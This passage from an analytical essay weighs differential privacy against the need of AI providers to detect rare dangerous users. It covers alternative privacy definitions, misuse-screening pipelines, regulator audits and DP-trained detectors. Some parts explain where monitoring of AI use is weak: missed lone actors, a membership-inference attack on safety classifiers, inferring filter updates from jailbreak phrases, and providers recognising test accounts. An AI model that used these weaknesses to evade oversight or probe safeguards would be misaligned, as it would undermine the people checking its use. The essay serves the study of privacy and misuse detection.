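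The 2019 paper illustrates the gain in accuracy with 20,000 artificial points scattered around a centre. A point is an anomaly if at most 24 points, including itself, lie close to it, and the task is to determine whether a given point is both in the data and an anomaly. At ε = 0.25, an ordinary DP mechanism that is equally reliable with and without an isolated point must be wrong at least 44 percent of the time. Under sensitive privacy at the same ε, accuracy rises as points become more isolated, while normal points keep their full protection. Raising k from 1 to 7 and then 14 extends that protection to more points at the edge. The paper also reports very high accuracy on various datasets.

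These results show that the method can find unusual records, as claimed, but they don't show whether those records belong to dangerous people.

How much sensitive privacy protects people depends on the rule for what is normal, as Asif and colleagues show with two extreme cases. If nobody counts as normal, a mechanism that publishes every record exactly still satisfies sensitive privacy. If every record counts as sensitive, the definition becomes ordinary DP. *A Guide for Private Outlier Analysis* (2020), by Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, therefore has two steps, the first of which is to choose the right specification of the problem. *DPOAD* (2022) has a similar aim but uses a different method. Data owners release noisy data to an outside analyst, who computes anomaly scores, and the owners then use what the analyst sends back to reduce the protection of anomalies.

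### A protected and a targeted population

Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, use counterterrorism and epidemics as motivating examples. They divide a population into protected people, who keep their privacy, and targeted people, who don't. At first, nobody knows who belongs to which group. An agency can find out by checking a person, such as through surveillance or a medical test, but each check is expensive and the budget covers only a small part of the population.

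The agency has a network of contacts, such as phone calls, and each person's private data is the set of their links. Under protected DP, two networks are neighbours if they contain the same targets and differ only in the links of one protected person. The definition therefore doesn't protect links between two targets or hide whether someone is a target.

#### How the search works

The search starts from one known target and alternates between two phases.

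In the first, the agency checks everyone with a direct link to a known target, beginning with those who have the most such links. If it finds a new target, it checks that person's contacts and continues until every remaining contact turns out to be protected. This finds everyone who is connected to the first target through a chain of other targets.

In the second phase, the agency looks for a separate group. It gives each unchecked person a closeness score, such as the number of acquaintances they share with the known targets. It adds Laplace noise to every score and checks people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a target. It then returns to the first phase.

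The output is the list of targets in the order the agency found them. The first phase adds no privacy loss, because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets. Each search for a new group adds ε, so finding k groups gives a total privacy loss of (k − 1)ε, however many people the agency checks.

#### How an arrest can expose an innocent person

Noise is useful even when the agency publishes only the names of targets, because acting on a correct result can still reveal something about somebody else. Suppose a doctor treats a member of a known terrorist cell and a man in another city who secretly belongs to a different cell. The man has no direct link to the known cell, but the agency notices him because he and the known member share the doctor, and it arrests him. Someone who knows how the search works and already suspects that the doctor treats both men can take the arrest as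 evidence that she does. With the noise, the agency would have been almost as likely to find the man if the doctor had never met him, so the arrest is only weak evidence that she treated him.

The noise doesn't protect her from the agency itself, which has the whole network. Because she is directly linked to a known target, the agency is certain to investigate her in the first phase, with no formal privacy loss. The definition covers what observers can learn from the list of targets, but not what the agency learns from its checks. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could satisfy the definition with ε = 0 by checking the entire population. They reject this because of the cost and because running background checks on everyone may be indefensible.

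#### The experiments

Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors linked by shared films and another of 956,043 scientists linked by shared papers. Neither network contains real targets, so they created some by simulating an infection that spread from one person to others, after which some of the infected became immune. They ran the private search 200 times and compared it with a search without noise.

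| How the targets are connected | Result of the private search |
|---|---|
| One group much larger than the rest | finds almost as many targets as the search without noise |
| Several fairly large groups | lags somewhat behind |
| Many small groups | both searches spend most of their checks on innocent people and find few targets |

The factor e^ε stayed below 2 and levelled off at about 1.17 when one group dominated. This is much stronger protection than most deployments of DP provide.

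The results look good for finding conspiracies and poor for finding lone actors. Lone actors are groups of one, so a population of them is an extreme version of the last row, where even the search without noise did badly. The noise in these tests had a standard deviation of about 28 shared acquaintances, so someone who shares only one or two with a known target would be placed almost at random in the queue. The agency must also know at least one target before the search can begin.

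### Protection in one direction

One-sided DP also classifies each record as protected or unprotected by a rule that doesn't depend on the rest of the data. It then applies the DP inequality in only one direction. Any output a provider publishes when someone's record is protected must be almost as likely if an unprotected record replaces it, but the reverse need not hold.

Under this definition, a provider could withhold every protected record and publish each unprotected one, unaltered, with probability q. A protected record is then always missing from the output, and an unprotected one is missing with probability 1 − q. The inequality requires 1 ≤ e^ε · (1 − q), so q can be at most 1 − e^(−ε), or 63 percent at ε = 1. A provider whose rule makes dangerous accounts unprotected could thus reveal a lone actor 63 percent of the time, while ordinary DP allows 0.27 percent.

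In exchange, a reader who sees a record knows for certain that it is one of the unprotected ones. Asif and colleagues, who favour a competing definition, say that one-sided DP allows attacks that infer whether a particular protected record is in the data. They also object that a fixed list of unprotected records can't capture people who are unusual only in comparison with others.

### More protection for unusual people

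Lui and Pass (2015) argue in *Outlier Privacy* that unusual people should get more protection than everyone else. In their example, a large company publishes a DP table of salaries, and its 100 managers all fall into one salary band far above the other employees. A reader can identify that band as the highest one with a noisy count of at least 50, which works about 99 percent of the time even at ε = 0.1. If the table also divides each band by HIV status, it can show that an unusually large share of the managers are HIV positive. DP hides each manager but not facts about the group, and in a group this small those facts are close to personal.

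In a table of counts, Lui and Pass call someone a k-outlier if at most k people, including that person, are in the same cell. One of their definitions gives every k-outlier a guarantee of ε/k and everyone else the usual ε. To meet it, the provider adds ordinary noise to all cells, then either suppresses the cells whose noisy counts are low or adds about k times as much noise to them. Large cells keep the accuracy they would lose if the provider protected groups of k everywhere.

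This is the worst case for a monitor. With k = 100 and ε = 1, even 100 accounts that share one dangerous method and are alone in their cell would be as hard to detect as a single account under ordinary DP, apart from a small δ.

A minimum count already meets the simplest form of outlier privacy. If a table leaves out every count of 100 or less, removing one person from a cell that small doesn't change what readers see. The minimum group sizes that Anthropic and OpenAI use for their published results work much the same way, so current practice is closer to Lui and Pass's position than to any definition that leaves anomalies unprotected.

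Two releases that each satisfy outlier privacy may not satisfy it together, because someone can be ordinary in each table and unusual in the combination. For example, many people may have a certain illness and many may live in a certain town, but perhaps only one person in the town has the illness.

In a table of counts, the sensitive privacy of Asif and colleagues removes protection from people who share a cell with few others, so that they are easy to find. Lui and Pass's outlier privacy gives the same people stronger protection because they would otherwise be easy to find.

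### Can a rule separate dangerous people from unusual ones?

Every definition that exempts some people from protection needs a rule for choosing them. Bittner and colleagues use a score, Asif and colleagues use the number of similar records, and Kearns and colleagues use the result of a resource-intensive check. The table below applies each rule to people a monitor of AI use might encounter.

| Person | High anomaly score | Few similar accounts | Costly check |
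|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor with openly dangerous requests | loses protection | loses protection | loses protection once checked |
| Lone actor whose requests look ordinary | keeps it | keeps it | loses it only if something prompts a check |
| Biosecurity researcher | may lose it | loses it if few colleagues do similar work | keeps it if the check is right, but only after an investigation |
| Patient with a rare disease | probably keeps it | loses it | loses it if the search is for infected people |
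| Dissident | depends on who designs the score | loses it if few others dare to ask | loses it if the authorities count dissent as a threat |

If a rule decides whom to protect by how similar their accounts are to other people's, the careful attacker gets the full guarantee and the patient doesn't. A score trained to recognise danger should do better, but dangerous people are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If ten of the 10 million accounts belonged to lone actors, and a rule flagged nine of them along with one in every 1,000 ordinary accounts, about 10,000 innocent people would lose their protection. For most of the flagged accounts to be dangerous, the rule would have to wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary account in a million.

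A resource-intensive follow-up check would clear most of the roughly 10,000 people flagged, if there were enough resources to check them all. Kearns and colleagues hope for a budget of about as many checks as there are targets, which here would be ten.

Checking a biosecurity researcher may not settle whether they mean harm. Kearns and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed status, which a check reveals correctly. An infection test comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, but intentions are harder to test for and can change. Anthropic had the influenza researcher's conversations and still didn't claim that the researcher meant harm. A score computed from those conversations can't establish intent if the full text doesn't.

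Whether a patient is protected depends on the purpose of the search. Someone with Ebola is an ordinary citizen with a right to medical privacy in a search for terrorists, but becomes a target in a search for Ebola cases, and protected DP then no longer covers their links to other patients. Kearns and colleagues mention the debate over the rights of infected people and of those who care for them, but their mathematics works for any division of the population and doesn't determine which division is fair.

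This is most worrying for dissidents, because a government that counts opposition activists as threats could run the same search and truthfully report a small ε for everyone else. Ordinary DP doesn't allow this because it has no list of exceptions, so a change of government doesn't change whom the guarantee covers.

#### Keeping the mistakes private

The best defence of these definitions is that flagging someone by mistake need not expose them publicly. Bittner and colleagues expect that the people their search flags will be screened further under suitable policies. If only a small team of investigators sees the 10,000 flagged accounts and quickly discards the innocent ones, a vaccine researcher may never notice that they were flagged. Kearns and colleagues add that privacy debates tend to be all or nothing, and that stating openly who loses protection is better than abandoning the guarantee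 for everyone.

Both points are reasonable, and they make the definitions more attractive for restricted searches than for public tables. But in a restricted search, innocent people whom the rule flags rely mainly on the investigators' discretion, because the formal guarantee no longer covers them.

If a provider publishes the rule that decides who is protected, attackers can keep their requests on the protected side, but users can't know whether the guarantee covers them unless the rule is public. Under sensitive privacy, they couldn't be sure even then, because a patient can lose protection when other people stop asking about the same disease.

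### Use with AI conversations

These proposals all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of the experiments above used conversations with an AI system. Their data included film casts, scientific co-authors, Yahoo's labelled anomalies and artificial data points. Neither Clio nor URANIA uses any of these definitions.

Applying these ideas to chat data would require more computing power and a rule for deciding when two conversations are similar, or which score marks one as dangerous. The privacy of millions of people would depend on that rule. Clusters of conversations change between runs, so the same person could be normal in one run and an anomaly in another. A provider with a good enough rule could also run it as a classifier on its own logs and find the dangerous account directly. An exemption in the privacy definition would then matter only for what the provider tells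 outsiders.

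## Detecting individuals before the private release

A defender of DP can accept these limits and still see no problem, because DP isn't designed to find individuals. A provider can search its raw logs for dangerous accounts and apply DP only to the statistics it publishes.

### How the two parts fit together

Much of the first part already exists. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* outlines how the company looks for misuse of Claude, and Guru and colleagues add details about cyberattacks. With a private release at the end, the whole arrangement would work like this:

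1. Classifiers check each request as it arrives. On Anthropic's most capable models, they block prohibited activity such as ransomware development. Riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make go through a verification programme for security professionals.
2. The provider looks for suspicious accounts. Anthropic uses detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.
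3. Investigators read the activity to find out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who they are.
4. The provider bans the accounts, improves its classifiers and, where relevant, informs governments and other companies.
5. Separately, the provider counts the week's accounts in each cell, adds noise and publishes the table.

Anthropic describes the first four steps. The fifth is hypothetical, since the summaries it publishes for research don't use DP.

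The limit on detecting one contributor doesn't apply to the first four steps, because the provider reads the messages directly and publishes nothing. The classifier described earlier catches nine out of ten lone actors but also flags about 10,000 innocent accounts. At the same false-alarm rate, a reader of the DP table has at most a 0.27 percent chance of detecting a given lone actor. If investigators had time to review only 500 innocent accounts, the provider would have to set the classifier to flag at most one innocent account in 20,000, and it would miss more lone actors.

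The reply is therefore right about what a provider can do, but only under central DP. Under local DP, the 0.27 percent limit applies to the provider's own investigators too, because nobody has collected the original messages.

### What an outside overseer can check

A regulator who sees only the private table can't tell whether the provider's search missed someone, because the table would look almost the same even if the provider had stopped screening accounts.

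The regulator can't solve this by searching a differentially private copy of the data. *DPOAD* points out that an analyst who receives data under ordinary DP can estimate the overall distribution well but can't accurately detect anomalies.

The provider could instead publish the number of cases its investigators have confirmed. Suppose it does this at ε = 1, each case is one account, and the true number is 0, 1 or 2. A reader who picks whichever of these is closest to the published figure will reach the following conclusions:

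| True number of cases | Reader concludes 0 | Reader concludes 1 | Reader concludes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

The reader misses a single case 61 percent of the time and, when there are no cases, wrongly concludes that there was at least one 30 percent of the time.

The figure is even less useful to a regulator who already expects cases to be rare. Suppose the regulator starts with a 90 percent probability of no cases, 8 percent of one and 2 percent of two. A published figure of 2 or more lowers the probability of no cases only to 71 percent, and a figure of 0 or less raises it to 97 percent. Whatever figure the provider published, the regulator would still think it most likely that there were no cases.

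Even this calculation may assume too little noise. One account can lead investigators to others, so removing it from the data could reduce the number of confirmed cases by more than one. If an account's messages expose ten accomplices, removing it lowers the count by 11, and noise designed for a difference of 1 doesn't provide the stated guarantee.

Noisy counts work much better for common kinds of misuse, such as the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. But even a single yearly count of mass-casualty plots would have to reach about eight before a regulator could reliably tell it from zero.

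The provider could drop the noise and publish exact counts of confirmed cases. A count of 1 would then mean that investigators had found someone, but a count of 0 could still mean either that there was nobody to find or that the search had failed. Missed cases are a bigger problem here than the noise, because even an exact count of confirmed cases leaves them out.

To learn about missed cases, an overseer has to test the search itself. It could open accounts that imitate attackers and see how many the provider catches. If the provider caught all 30 test accounts, the overseer could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten attackers of that kind. This requires no access to other people's conversations, but the overseer would learn little about how well the search catches methods the testers haven't thought of, and the provider might learn to recognise the test accounts.

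An inspector with access to the logs could look for real actors the classifier missed. Reading accounts at random would rarely find one, since a sample of 10,000 from 10 million accounts has only about a 1 percent chance of including any of ten missed actors. Reading accounts that the classifier almost flagged would work better. But the inspector would then see users' raw messages, and the DP guarantee doesn't protect those users from the inspector.

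### Case studies, bans and classifiers as releases

Providers also publish facts about individuals they have caught. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 gives the online aliases of one French-speaking criminal and explains how that person searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. This description could not have been written without that person's data, so in the reference setting, DP would allow it to appear with a probability of at most one in 100 million.

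Publishing the case can still be justified, because it warns other companies and few people would say an extortionist has a right to be hidden in the statistics. But the provider can't then claim that DP covers everything it publishes about its users. In practice, the provider has exempted a target from protection, as some alternative privacy definitions allow. Here, though, its staff decide each case, and no mathematical guarantee covers the other people involved.

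Outsiders can also learn something from a ban. Colleagues who share an account notice when it stops working, and anyone following a network of fake news sites may notice when the articles stop. If the provider bans an account solely for its own messages, the owner learns little about anyone else from the ban, but if investigators found the account through another customer's messages, the ban may be evidence about that customer.

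Improved classifiers can also reveal information. Partition selection almost never releases a jailbreak phrase that only one account has used. But if the provider adds the phrase to its filter, someone who tests the phrase before and after the change can infer that the provider has found it, perhaps in a user's conversation.

A classifier trained on users' conversations can also reveal to an outsider which conversations it was trained on. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that concentrates on ambiguous conversations, on the theory that a classifier that is unusually confident about a hard case has probably memorised it. Against a classifier that detects users who need emotional support, the attack identified 19 percent of the distress conversations in the training data, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.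 That was 3.5 times as many as existing attacks found alone.

The attacker in these tests already had the text of each conversation and could see the classifier's exact scores, which an ordinary chatbot user can't. The attack confirms that a known conversation was in the training data but doesn't reveal unknown ones. It still matters for rare kinds of misuse, because developers who have few examples often duplicate them to balance the data. The attack became more accurate when Hughes and colleagues used each example two or four times, while training on paraphrases made it less accurate.

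They also tried adding Laplace noise to the classifier's scores. Small amounts made the attack somewhat less accurate and reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. They did not calculate an ε for this defence. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can average it out by submitting the same conversation repeatedly. DP training offers a firmer guarantee, because querying the finished model, however many times, is post-processing and does not weaken it.

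### What DP training does to a detector

Most developers who train neural networks with DP use DP-SGD. Like ordinary training, it works through small batches of examples and calculates a gradient for each example, which is the adjustment to the model that would fit that example better. DP-SGD then shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise before adjusting the model. Shortening the gradients limits how far one example can move the model, and the noise hides the movement it does cause.

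#### Rare classes are harder to learn

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that training with differential privacy (DP) reduced accuracy more on rare examples than on common ones. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training gave 97 percent accuracy on 8 and 99 percent on the common digit 2. Training with DP at ε = 6.23 gave 77 percent on 8 and 98 percent on 2.

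A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each of their gradients. Shortening the gradients or adding noise, each on its own, gave 93 percent accuracy on 8. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred only when the two were combined. With only 50 examples of the digit, the network could not learn it at all at an ε below 10.

A provider is likely to have far fewer examples of people planning mass-casualty attacks than of ordinary users. In *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple classifier that separates two groups by a single measurement, and found that the error from privacy noise grows in proportion to the ratio of common to rare examples. As with small counts, noise affects small groups more, because the noise in a group's average is inversely proportional to the group's size. The datasets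 in their experiments had ratios between 8.6 and 130, whereas ten lone actors among 10 million accounts would be a ratio of about one million.

Copying the rare examples doesn't get around this. If a developer adds ten copies of each person's rare record before training, that person's data appears in 11 records, and the guarantee weakens from ε to 11ε. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' tests, the best approach on average was to generate artificial data with DP, balance the two groups in it, and train an ordinary model on the result. This approach worked most reliably on the datasets with the most rare examples.

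#### Outliers can be easier to notice

Du, Jia and Song (2019) used the same weakness to improve outlier detection in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. Records unlike the rest are hard to rebuild, so a large error marks an outlier. If the training data already contains outliers, an ordinary network may memorise them and rebuild them well, so the method can miss them. Training with DP makes this memorisation less likely.

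The experiment mixed images of letters into a collection of handwritten digits and measured how well the network found the letters. The scores below combine the share of letters found with the share of flagged images that were letters, and a perfect score is 100.

| Share of letters in the training data | Ordinary training | DP, moderate noise | DP, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 100 | 90.2 |
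| 0.5% | 92.1 | 98.3 | 91.9 |
| 5% | 84.3 | 94.9 | 96.6 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 81.9 | 97.1 |

DP helped most when letters were common enough for the ordinary network to learn them. When letters made up only 0.1 percent, there was almost nothing to improve, and strong noise made the results worse. Ten lone actors among 10 million accounts would be a thousand times rarer than that, so an ordinary detector would probably not have learned their behaviour.

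Du and colleagues also tested a detector for abnormal activity in computer system logs. The best earlier results were 619 missed cases among 16,838 abnormal sessions and 833 false alarms among 553,366 normal ones. DP training reduced these to 383 missed cases and 762 false alarms. With less noise, DP training gave 123 missed cases but 1,040 false alarms.

This was a real improvement, but the training data contained only normal sessions, so DP can't have helped by limiting what the model learned from abnormal ones. Perhaps it kept the model from fitting unusual normal sessions too closely. The setting with the fewest missed cases also had a noise level of only 0.25. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed at least 0.7 to keep ε below 10 in their own experiment, so the formal guarantee was probably weak. A detector of AI misuse with similar false-alarm rates would flag 14,000 to 19,000 innocent people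 among 10 million accounts.

#### Why both results can be true

Both papers found that a DP-trained model fits rare examples poorly. This hurts a classifier that has to learn to recognize attacks from a few known cases, but it can help a detector that learns ordinary use and flags whatever doesn't fit. Du and colleagues write that their method exploits the effect Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described.

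Neither result conflicts with the limit on detecting one contributor. In Du and colleagues' method, DP hides whether the model was trained on a particular record, but doesn't protect a record that the detector later examines. The detector can flag a dangerous account because it computes its score directly from that account's data.

A DP-trained model is then more likely to flag innocent people whose data it fits poorly. In another of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, DP reduced accuracy much more for tweets in African-American English than for those in standard American English. An anomaly detector with the same weakness might treat an uncommon dialect, a rare disease or an unusual profession as suspicious.

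#### Later results

Later research has largely confirmed the unequal loss of accuracy. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, compared typical and unusual images in two standard collections. Accuracy was nearly the same for both without DP, but significantly lower for the unusual images at ε = 8. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the unequal loss to differences between groups in how strong their distinguishing features are, how much clipping shortens their gradients, and how many examples they have.

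Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for DP sometimes gives a better balance of accuracy and fairness but doesn't reliably remove the gap. Trying many settings on private data also leaks information. Stopping DP-SGD from shortening gradients below a minimum length is more promising. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that this can significantly improve accuracy for the worst-affected class.

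The benefit for anomaly detection has held up less well. In the results below, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard outlier detector, average over several datasets, ε up to 10 | 0.729 | 0.651 |
| Detector with the *ALTBI* training techniques, same conditions | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| Two detectors of abnormal heart recordings, ε = 1 | 0.741 and 0.731 | about 0.610 for both |

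The first two rows come from *ALTBI* (2024), which presents a way of training outlier detectors, and the last from *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026). In the ECG study, the noise at ε = 1 kept the detectors from learning what normal recordings look like, which they need in order to recognise abnormal ones. This agrees with Du and colleagues' warning that too much noise ruins the model.

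DP training therefore seems worth considering mainly to protect the people whose conversations are used to train a detector. It may improve detection when the training data contains many unnoticed outliers, but a provider shouldn't count on it to help find lone actors. None of these experiments with DP training used records of people misusing AI.

### The objection to screening everyone

The two-part arrangement protects users from readers of the published table, but not from the provider. One civil-liberties objection is that the provider searches everyone's private conversations without reason to suspect them. People may stop asking about illness, politics or weapons if they know that software screens their questions and that staff may read them. The search can also expand. Hughes and colleagues describe classifiers that follow a user across many conversations to look for lasting distress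 or emotional dependency. A system that does this for a user's benefit could also look for political dissent if a government demanded it.

The usual reply is that a hosted chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it. An automatic check adds no human reader unless it finds something, and the harm it might prevent is very large. A narrow search mainly affects the few accounts it flags, whereas requiring verified identities would burden every user. The provider can also limit the search to a short list of catastrophic harms, delete old logs, record which employees view an account, and let people appeal bans.

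I find this reply persuasive only if the search is narrow and accurate. Processing a question to answer it is different from judging the person who asked it. If the classifier wrongly flags one account in 1,000 every week, staff could open the conversations of up to 520,000 innocent people in a year, or about 5 percent of all users. At an error rate of one in a million, the figure would be about 520.

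DP statistics can help the public judge this part of the arrangement. Each week, the provider could publish how many accounts were flagged by classifiers, opened by staff, cleared by investigators and banned. One account might appear in all four counts, so at ε = 1 the noise in each would have a standard deviation of about 5.7, which is negligible beside 10,000 flagged accounts. If the provider reported honestly, readers would notice if the number opened by staff doubled, but they couldn't tell whether the number of confirmed attackers had risen from 0 to 1.
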